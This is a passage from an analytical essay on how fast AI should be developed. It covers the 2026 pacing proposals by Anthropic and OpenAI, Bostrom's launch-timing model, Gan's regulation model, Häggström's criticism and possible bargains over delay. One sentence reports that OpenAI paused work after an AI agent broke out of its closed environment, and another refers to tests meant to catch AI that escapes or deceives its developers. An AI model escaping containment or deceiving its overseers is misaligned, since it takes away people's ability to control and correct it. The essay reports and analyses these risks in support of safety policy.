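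Labour's share of income would be a better indicator for the economy as a whole. A large, lasting fall as AI spread would suggest that the economy depended less on people, but recessions, trade and the market power of large firms also affect the share. A steady share in 2026 would not be very reassuring, because in Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model wages rise during early automation and collapse later. A fall by itself would not show whether the share would have ended at the same level after a slower transition.

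### The pacing measures of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals for controlling the pace of AI. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. He said no security incident had prompted the delay.

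*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A commenter added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that sets this period at perhaps 60 to 90 days at first and lets a government agency extend it. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Amodei still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

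The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled how much time these steps would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median estimates:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining, while other research continues | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day waiting period throughout the rise of advanced AI | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can automate nearly all white-collar work |
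| 60–90-day waiting period from January 2027, for every improvement to a model | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research, and 3.5–5 months until it can automate nearly all white-collar work |

Lifland calls the figures highly uncertain and thinks the first is slightly too low. He favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

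The figures for white-collar work matter most for gradual disempowerment, because they concern when employers could do without most office workers. Even five months is only about a tenth of the four years that the law in the earlier example took to come into force. The six-week delay could still improve safety if Anthropic uses it to make the next model better aligned, a benefit that the estimate of 2 to 3 days doesn't measure. But better security and alignment mainly protect against theft, misuse and AI that resists control, and people can also lose influence to AI that is secure and obedient.

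Some of Amodei's other proposals bear more directly on human influence. He wants independent evaluators to have roughly the same access as employees, and governments to be able to block both the release of a model and its use inside the company. A government that could actually block an AI company's models would still help decide the future, but only as long as its officials could judge the evidence without simply accepting another AI's advice.

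OpenAI's proposal starts from the loss of human influence, and gives human empowerment as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. It has not said where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

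OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes stop development. Constantin reports that, by the company's own account, it halted work on its strongest models in September, including training and testing, because an AI agent had broken out of its closed environment. That halt was a response to a sudden danger. The Decoder reported that in June the company had also supported slowing development when needed so that "societal resilience" could keep pace, which is closer to what gradual disempowerment would require.

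A limit on how far AI may surpass people would not stop AI from replacing them. An AI that was no better than a good accountant but a hundred times cheaper would satisfy any such limit and still take most accountants' jobs. The limit might, however, make it easier for people to take power back, by keeping them able to understand and correct the most powerful systems.

None of these steps would stop people from giving up power willingly. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported in November on a debate over whether people should step aside for a utopia run by AI. Some people at Anthropic reportedly believe sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over decision-making. Amodei denied wanting people to surrender their free will, and Castro quotes him as saying AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". A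 waiting period would delay such a handover slightly, but voters or managers who wanted the handover could still go ahead afterward.

Slowing the adoption of AI would address gradual disempowerment more directly than slowing research. Bostrom mentions employment laws that make layoffs harder as one policy that would slow AI as a side effect. Sahoo's requirement for human deliberation would slow particular decisions without slowing AI research. Either measure would make a country or company less competitive against rivals that did not adopt it, so both need much the same coordination as a pause.

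### What would count for or against an effect of speed

Faster development would almost certainly make any loss of influence happen sooner, but whether it also makes that loss more likely is still unknown. The case that it does is strongest where laws, training and alignment research need a certain number of years however fast AI develops, and weakest where nobody has a plan for using the extra time that slower development would provide.

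Researchers could test part of this by comparing organisations that use the same AI but adopted it at different speeds. Suppose two benefits offices each let AI prepare 80 per cent of their decisions, but one reached that level in a year and the other in six. Researchers could plant errors to see whether staff noticed them, have each office work without AI for a week, and check how often claimants got wrong decisions changed.

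A comparison between an office that adopted AI quickly and one that adopted it slowly has to be at the same level of AI use. Until the slower office reaches that level, the faster one will have delegated more on any given date, which shows only that it started losing influence earlier. If the faster office did worse at the same level of use, this would be evidence that speed itself erodes human influence. If both did equally well or badly, the amount of delegation would seem to matter more than how fast it happened. If the slower office did worse because its experienced staff had retired, that would count against slowing down.

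Careful managers may both adopt AI slowly and train their staff well, which would make a slow pace look more protective than it is. Delays that nobody chose, such as a contract dispute or late software delivery, would be a fairer test. Comparisons between countries have the same problem, since a government able to slow AI down is probably also better at controlling it in other ways.

Pauses can provide evidence too, if people record beforehand what they hope to achieve. If governments used a year's delay to pass enforceable laws, train people to check AI decisions or give citizens a stake in AI companies, and those changes lasted after development resumed, that would support slowing down. If firms delegated just as much to AI a year later and the law was still as far behind, the delay would only have postponed the outcome.

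These tests measure influence, not survival. To learn whether faster development makes extinction more likely, developers would have to track whether extra months of alignment work reduced dangerous behaviour in equally capable models, including behaviour the models had not been trained to avoid. Even a clear improvement would not show that the work was enough to keep people alive under a superintelligence, or to let them keep a share of power.

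## Working out the preferred pace for each evaluator

Delaying superintelligence gives researchers time in which they can reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime, and other disasters may strike. The best date therefore depends on whose losses count. Two people who accept the same forecast can disagree by decades, with one wanting superintelligence now and the other wanting it in the 2060s.

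### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom turns his choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it into a choice of date. Before the launch, people die at a constant yearly rate *m*₀. A successful launch cuts that rate to *m*₁, and a failed one kills everybody. The chance of failure starts at *P*₀ and shrinks by the same fraction each year as safety research advances. Someone who launches after *t* years can expect this many years of life:

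*E*(*t*) = [1 − exp(−*m*₀*t*)] / *m*₀ + exp(−*m*₀*t*) × [1 − *P*₀ exp(−*rt*)] / *m*₁

The first term is the ordinary life they live before the launch. The second is their chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times their life expectancy afterwards. The rate *r* is −ln(1 − yearly fall in risk), so a fall of 10 per cent a year makes *r* about 0.105.

Waiting slightly longer gives a person a little more ordinary life and a slightly safer launch, but it also adds to their chance of dying before the launch. These effects balance when the risk has fallen to

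*P** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

The best delay is the time the risk takes to fall that far:

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*P*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the risk is already below *P**, the formula gives a negative number and the best choice is to launch at once. *P** is 18.6 per cent if we use Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 before a launch and 1/1,400 after it, and the risk falls by 10 per cent a year. In Bostrom's table for this rate of progress, the best choice is to launch immediately if the initial risk is 5 per cent, wait eight months if it is 20 per cent, 9.4 years if it is 50 per cent and 13.8 years if it is 80 per cent.

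### What a self-interested person would choose

Suppose launching today would bring a 10 per cent chance of extinction, a 30 per cent chance of comfortable powerlessness and a 60 per cent chance of flourishing. Suppose also that each year of waiting cuts the chances of extinction and powerlessness by a tenth of their current level. These invented figures are milder than those used earlier to compare launching with never launching.

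Ending up comfortable but powerless costs a self-interested person 1 − *q* of a flourishing life, so the risk that matters to them is

*P*₀ = *e* + (1 − *q*)*d* = 0.10 + 0.30(1 − *q*)

To find the best delay, multiply this by 5.37, which is (*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁), take the natural logarithm and divide by 0.105:

| Value of *q* | *P*₀ | *P*₀ × 5.37 | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.54 | None |
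| 0.75 | 17.5% | 0.94 | None |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.34 | 2.8 years |
| 0.3 | 31% | 1.66 | 4.8 years |
| 0 | 40% | 2.15 | 7.3 years |

Someone who doesn't mind being powerless (*q* = 1) gains about 14 expected years from waiting a year, because the risk of extinction falls by one percentage point and a successful launch is worth 1,400 years. But they have a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year and missing a launch worth 1,260 expected years, an expected loss of about 31 years. Someone with *q* = 0.5 gains 35 years from the same wait and loses 26, so they are better off waiting.

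Delay is better than launching now when *q* is below about 0.71. The middle value of 0.75 is just above that, so a person who holds it would narrowly prefer to launch now. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the cut-off rises to 0.83, and the same person would wait 1.4 years. If flourishing years were also twice as good as today's, the cut-off would drop to 0.51. With the earlier, more pessimistic probabilities of 20 per cent for extinction and 78 per cent for comfortable powerlessness, a person with no discount rate and a *q* of 0.75 would wait about seven years.

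The assumption about death rates matters more than any of these. Bostrom turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant 2.5 per cent risk of dying each year. Most people actually face a low risk for decades and a high one near the end of their lives. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.78 per cent of the world's population a year, less than a third of the rate in his model. A short delay therefore means far fewer deaths among people alive today than the model implies.

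If the death rate during the wait is 0.78 per cent, *P** drops from 18.6 to 6.2 per cent. The best delay for the average living person is then 4.5 years at *q* = 1, 9.8 years at 0.75 and 13.2 years at 0.5. These delays are slightly too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, assuming a constant death rate biases the model towards launching early, and the result that a contented powerless person should launch immediately depends on that assumption.

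### What an impartial evaluator would choose

For someone who adds up all future lives, the main cost of waiting is the chance that some other disaster destroys civilisation's prospects before the launch. Suppose that nuclear war, engineered disease and the like carry a combined risk *b* of 0.1 per cent a year. Suppose also that the evaluator counts extinction and comfortable powerlessness as equally total losses, so that *P*₀ is the full 40 per cent. The chance of reaching flourishing is

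*F*(*t*) = exp(−*bt*) × [1 − *P*₀ exp(−*rt*)]

Binder's model of deployment risk supplies the rule for choosing *t*. The evaluator should wait until the chance of a successful launch is growing, in proportional terms, no faster than the background risk. That happens when the risk from AI has fallen to

*P** = *b* / (*b* + *r*) = 0.001 / 0.106 = 0.94%

The risk of a failed launch takes ln(42.5)/0.105, or about 36 years, to fall from 40 per cent to 0.94 per cent. Waiting that long raises the chance of flourishing from 60 per cent to 96 per cent. In the first year, waiting adds about 4 percentage points to the chance of a successful launch and loses only 0.06 points to background risk, so an impartial evaluator has no reason to hurry.

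A background risk of 1 per cent a year would shorten the best delay to about 15 years, and a risk of 0.01 per cent would lengthen it to about 57. If Nesov is right that a world able to enforce a pause could also prevent most other disasters, the longer figure is more plausible.

The value of what the AIs would make of the universe has less effect than one might expect. If they would achieve a fraction *a* of the value of a flourishing future, whether or not they left people alive, losing the future to them costs only 1 − *a*, and *P*₀ becomes 0.40(1 − *a*):

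| Value of *a* | Best delay |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 39 years |
| 0 | 36 years |
| 0.3 | 32 years |
| 0.5 | 29 years |
| 0.9 | 14 years |
| 0.98 or more | None |

Each halving of the loss shortens the delay by only 6.6 years. An evaluator who thinks the AIs would do half as well as people should still wait nearly three decades. Only someone who thinks they would do about as well, or better, should launch at once.

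These long delays assume that safety research keeps cutting the risk by a tenth every year for decades, which is optimistic. If progress stopped after ten years, with the total risk at 14 per cent, further waiting would only add background risk, so the best delay would be ten years. The chance of flourishing would then be 85 per cent.

### How quickly safety research works

The economist Li Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, and builds a model of AI regulation around this uncertainty. Gan fits the model to the judgements of the AI Futures Project, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 per cent if development takes 18 months to go from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts, and at about 40 per cent under a strict safety regime. Catastrophe here means an irreversible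 loss of human control, so it could include comfortable powerlessness.

The fit implies that a month of research at a laboratory's usual level of effort removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger, or about 64 per cent a year. Gan presents this as a consequence of one group's judgements and not as an estimate. Applied to the timing example, it gives very different delays from a slower rate:

| Yearly fall in both risks | Self-interested, *q* = 1 | Self-interested, *q* = 0.5 | Self-interested, *q* = 0 | Impartial |
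|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 148 years |
| 10% | None | 2.8 years | 7.3 years | 36 years |
| 64% | 1.4 years | 2.3 years | 2.8 years | 5.8 years |

When safety research is slow, a self-interested person gives up on it, while the impartial evaluator waits more than a century. When it is fast, everyone wants a delay of one to six years. Finding out how well safety research works could therefore settle more of the disagreement about pace than any argument about ethics.

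No single developer could wait 36 years, since the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would catch up in about a year if the leader stopped advancing. Gan therefore considers a regulator that works within that year. It would cap the monthly danger at about 1.6 per cent for each of three companies and allow no stage of development to arrive more than 12 months late. No policy can meet both limits unless the productivity of safety research is at least 57 per cent of its fitted value.

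One policy that achieves this at 69 per cent is to spend the first year entirely on safety and then follow the original development path a year late. Because computing power keeps growing, a laboratory that starts a year late can make the same progress with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. The risk of catastrophe would be 8 per cent, and customers would lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. Everyone in the 64 per cent row of the table would want at least this much delay, even the self-interested person who does not mind being powerless.

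Research might also reduce the risk of extinction faster than the risk of comfortable powerlessness, since better alignment would not stop people from losing influence to obedient AIs. Suppose the first risk still falls by 10 per cent a year but the second falls by only 2 per cent. A self-interested person with a *q* of 0.5 would then launch at once instead of waiting 2.8 years, because waiting no longer improves their prospects enough. The impartial evaluator would wait about 92 years instead of 36, for an 87 per cent chance of flourishing.

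If safety research left the risk of powerlessness at 30 per cent however long it continued, the impartial evaluator would wait about 26 years, purely to reduce the risk of extinction. If every extinction that researchers prevented became comfortable powerlessness instead, the chance of flourishing would stay at 60 per cent, and an impartial evaluator who counted both outcomes as total losses would have no reason to wait. A long delay therefore needs a plan for keeping people in power as well as alive.

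Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once developers have a system nearly ready to deploy, and his later models include it. In many of these models, the best plan is to reach that point sooner than the world otherwise would and then pause for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But if developers hurried to that point, people who are losing influence to weaker AI would have less time to respond.

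He also models safety tests. The developers do not know whether the risk starts at 1 per cent, 99 per cent or one of five levels in between, and they run a new test each time research has cut the risk by a fifth. The probability that a system fails a test equals its current risk. The best plan is then to launch soon after good results and wait after bad ones, instead of setting a date in advance. A laboratory test could catch an AI that tries to escape or deceive its developers, but it could not show whether voters and firms would hand over their power during the following thirty years.

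### Caring about both

Most people care about their own lives and about humanity's future, so neither calculation describes them. One way to combine the two is to call a certain flourishing life of 1,400 years 1 on the self-interested scale, call certain flourishing for civilisation 1 on the impartial scale, and give the impartial scale a weight *W*:

Score = *W* × *F*(*t*) + (1 − *W*) × *E*(*t*)/1,400

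For a mixed evaluator who does not mind being powerless personally (*q* = 1), the timing example gives these results:

| Impartial weight *W* | Best delay | Chance of flourishing | Own expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 21% | None | 60% | 1,260 |
| 25% | 1.1 years | 64% | 1,242 |
| 50% | 9 years | 84% | 1,083 |
| 75% | 19 years | 93% | 874 |
| 90% | 27 years | 95% | 720 |
| 100% | 36 years | 96% | 597 |

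With equal weights, the evaluator stops waiting after nine years because another year would add about 1.5 percentage points to the chance of flourishing and reduce their own prospects by about 1.5 per cent of a full life. Waiting nine years raises that chance by 24 points but takes away 177 of their own expected years. Lowering *q* to 0.5 lengthens the best delay only to about 12 years, so *q* matters less to someone who gives real weight to the far future.

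These weights mean something only on the chosen scale, and nothing forces anyone to choose that one. A year of one's own life and a share of the cosmic endowment have no natural common unit. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, discuss the same difficulty for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. For theories that share no unit, they favour scaling each one so that its verdicts vary equally across the options. Equal weights give very different answers in the timing example under different scales:

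| Common scale | Best delay at equal weights |
|---|---|
| A full life and certain flourishing each count as 1 | 9 years |
| On each side, the best launch date in the next 36 years counts as 1 and the worst as 0 | 11.5 years |
| Launch dates in the next 36 years vary equally in value on each side | About 13 years |
| Civilisation's whole future counts as much as ten of one's own full lives | 28 years |
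| Civilisation's whole future counts as much as a tenth of one's own full life | None |
| Everybody's welfare counts in the same unit | 36 years |

The first three rows give each side similar influence, and their results agree to within a few years. The last row simply adds up welfare, so the evaluator's own life counts as one among perhaps 10²³, and any noticeable weight on impartial welfare determines the result.

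A mixed evaluator can avoid some of this by asking directly what they would sacrifice, such as what chance of dying today they would accept to raise the chance that civilisation flourishes from 60 to 61 per cent. Someone who would accept a 1 per cent chance is using roughly equal weights on the first scale. Someone who would accept no more than a quarter of 1 per cent has an impartial weight of about 20 per cent and should not want any delay. People may answer such questions badly, but they can at least imagine making the choice.

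### Häggström's criticism

Bostrom calculates the delay only for people alive today. Häggström calls the sentence in which Bostrom sets future generations aside a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom answer anyone who finds his recommendations reckless by saying that they merely follow from the assumed standpoint. Häggström considers this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under criticism. He thinks scholars are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if a disaster might come before they publish the rest.

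Häggström also complains that the paper counts years of good life and mostly ignores what people want. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of a thousand years. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which Häggström admits may be too much, but he thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

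Bostrom had answered similar objections in the forum discussion of his paper. He wrote that the person-affecting view might be one voice in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which each moral view has delegates who negotiate. He compared the analysis to advice for a surgical patient, who still makes the final decision. He also said one can study the consequences of a launch date without settling who should choose it. A reader predicted that people would quote the paper as a case for acceleration despite its disclaimer about policy, and Bostrom agreed this was plausible.

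These replies answer the charge that the paper hides its assumptions, since even its title limits the analysis to existing people, but they do less to answer the complaint about what it leaves out. In the timing example, adding the impartial standpoint moves the best date from now to 36 years from now, so a reader who sees only the calculation for existing people sees only the half that favours speed. Bostrom says he planned an impartial analysis but put it off because of length, and that it might never get done.

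Another reader in the discussion pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality. Their odds would have been worse, because they had no technology with a realistic chance of success. But a generation that thought it had one would have risked the existence of everyone born later, including the people now doing the calculation.

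The calculations also strengthen Häggström's point about consent. The best date ranges from today to decades away depending on a person's age, *q* and concern for the future, so no date is best for everybody. Whoever picks one is settling a conflict between people, and they do not get permission to do so by averaging over the population.

### Trading comfort for patience

Delegates in a moral parliament would not need a common scale if they could strike a bargain. Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that competing groups may each expect to do better from a compromise than from a winner-take-all fight. A bargain is especially promising here because the two sides want different things. Living people mostly want long, safe and comfortable lives. These interests are satiable, and a tiny share of the cosmic endowment could meet them. People with linear values want the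 rest of the endowment put to good use and can wait for it.

In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give an example of such a division. People with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into their idea of utopia, total utilitarians get all the other galaxies, and each side gets nearly everything it wanted. Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend giving easily satisfied views the small share they need, because this would take so little from everyone else. They also list different attitudes to time as a reason to trade, since some groups want goods soon and others do not mind when they get them.

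A bargain about pace could follow the same lines. Living people would accept a later launch in return for a guaranteed minimum of income, housing, medical care and personal freedom, whoever or whatever ended up in charge. In the timing example, a nine-year delay raises the chance of flourishing by 24 percentage points. If the guarantee took one galaxy out of 4 billion, people with linear values would gain almost a quarter of the future's value in exchange for a negligible share of it.

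It is hard to give the living something they would not get anyway. A person who already expects a comfortable but powerless life, and doesn't mind it, gains nothing from a guarantee of comfort. The guarantee is worth much more to people who fear poverty, think only the rich will get the new medicine, or expect AI guardians to make their personal choices for them. For a person with *q* = 1, a nine-year delay would be worth accepting only if it made life after a successful launch about 17 per cent longer or better.

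Better medicine during the wait would compensate people more usefully. If it raised the average person's remaining life without superintelligence from 40 years to 100, that person would lose about 22 expected years from a nine-year delay instead of 177. Someone with a *q* of 0.5 would then want to wait almost 11 years instead of 2.8. Bostrom gives a stronger example, in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years. They might then sensibly wait 50 years for superintelligence, with less risk of death over that time than they would face in ten years at current rates. People with linear values who want a long delay therefore have a good reason to fund research on ageing now. Bostrom doubts that such research will reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the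 world.

The bargain could fail in several ways, most obviously because the promise might not be enforced. Forethought suggests that superintelligence could make contracts iron-clad, but people would have to give up their years of waiting before it existed, so ordinary laws and governments would have to keep the promise enforceable through the launch. If people were gradually losing influence in the meantime, they would have less power to enforce the guarantee when it came due than when they agreed to it. They should therefore insist on receiving some of the payment early, for instance as medicine, shares in AI companies or legal rights that take effect before the launch.

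The date of the agreement also matters because people may be harder to satisfy once they are very rich. Forethought notes that people today still lack goods whose value falls quickly once they have enough. Later, they may want only things they can never have enough of, such as thousands of copies of themselves or collections of galaxies. Present-day billionaires give some reason for concern, since great wealth has not led them to spend most of their income on other people. By the essay's estimate, they give away about $50 billion a year, only about 6 per cent of what their fortunes could earn.

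Threats could also spoil a deal. In the essay's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so Alice can extract resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat many of them. A group that cared only about its own comfort could similarly threaten to launch a dangerous AI unless others kept paying it to wait. If only a few people hold power, they may not need to bargain with anyone else.

Rival states are a further problem because a delay by only one side mainly benefits the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each weigh the danger of catastrophe against the fear of being overtaken. Both pause if each considers the danger great enough. A leader that fears catastrophe and is confident of winning may pause even if its rival does not. If both fear losing the race more than they fear catastrophe, both race, even if they recognise that racing will probably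 end in catastrophe. An agreement between living people and future-minded ones would hold in the first two cases, but in the third only if it also changed what the states feared.

A delay could also outlast its purpose. Bostrom compares repeated postponement to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water every time. This could happen even if everyone was consistent, because those in charge might always be people healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. By the agreed date, a new group with the same preference would have replaced them. Fixing the date in advance would help, but it would also commit people to launching even if safety research had failed. An agreement that tied the launch to a measured level of risk would avoid that, provided both sides trusted the measurement.

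Above all, the old and the seriously ill cannot wait. The timing example looks very different to people with different life expectancies, again assuming a constant yearly risk of death:

| Remaining life expectancy without superintelligence | Best delay at *q* = 1 | Best delay at *q* = 0.5 | Best delay at *q* = 0 | Expected years lost to a nine-year delay at *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | None | None | None | 707 |
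| 20 years | None | None | 2.2 years | 395 |
| 40 years | None | 2.8 years | 7.3 years | 177 |
| 60 years | None | 6.2 years | 10.6 years | 93 |

Anyone with less than about 14 years left to live would benefit most from an immediate launch, even if they thought a powerless life no better than death. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose from a gamble, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should favour an earlier date. At today's death rate, about 560 million people would die during a nine-year delay. In the timing example, the delay would reduce the chance of extinction from 10 to 3.9 per cent, which would save about 490 million of today's 8 billion people on average, but those saved would mostly be younger than those who died during the delay.

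A guarantee that starts after the launch is worthless to someone who dies before it. People who wanted a delay could offer the old and ill only benefits that arrive sooner, such as good care, early access to experimental treatments or cryonic preservation, along with security for their families. Bostrom notes that an old person with a beloved grandchild may prefer a later launch than they would from self-interest alone, and a safer future for that child might be enough to compensate some of them. Those without such ties would lose their only chance of a much longer life, and a majority vote for delay would not compensate them for that.
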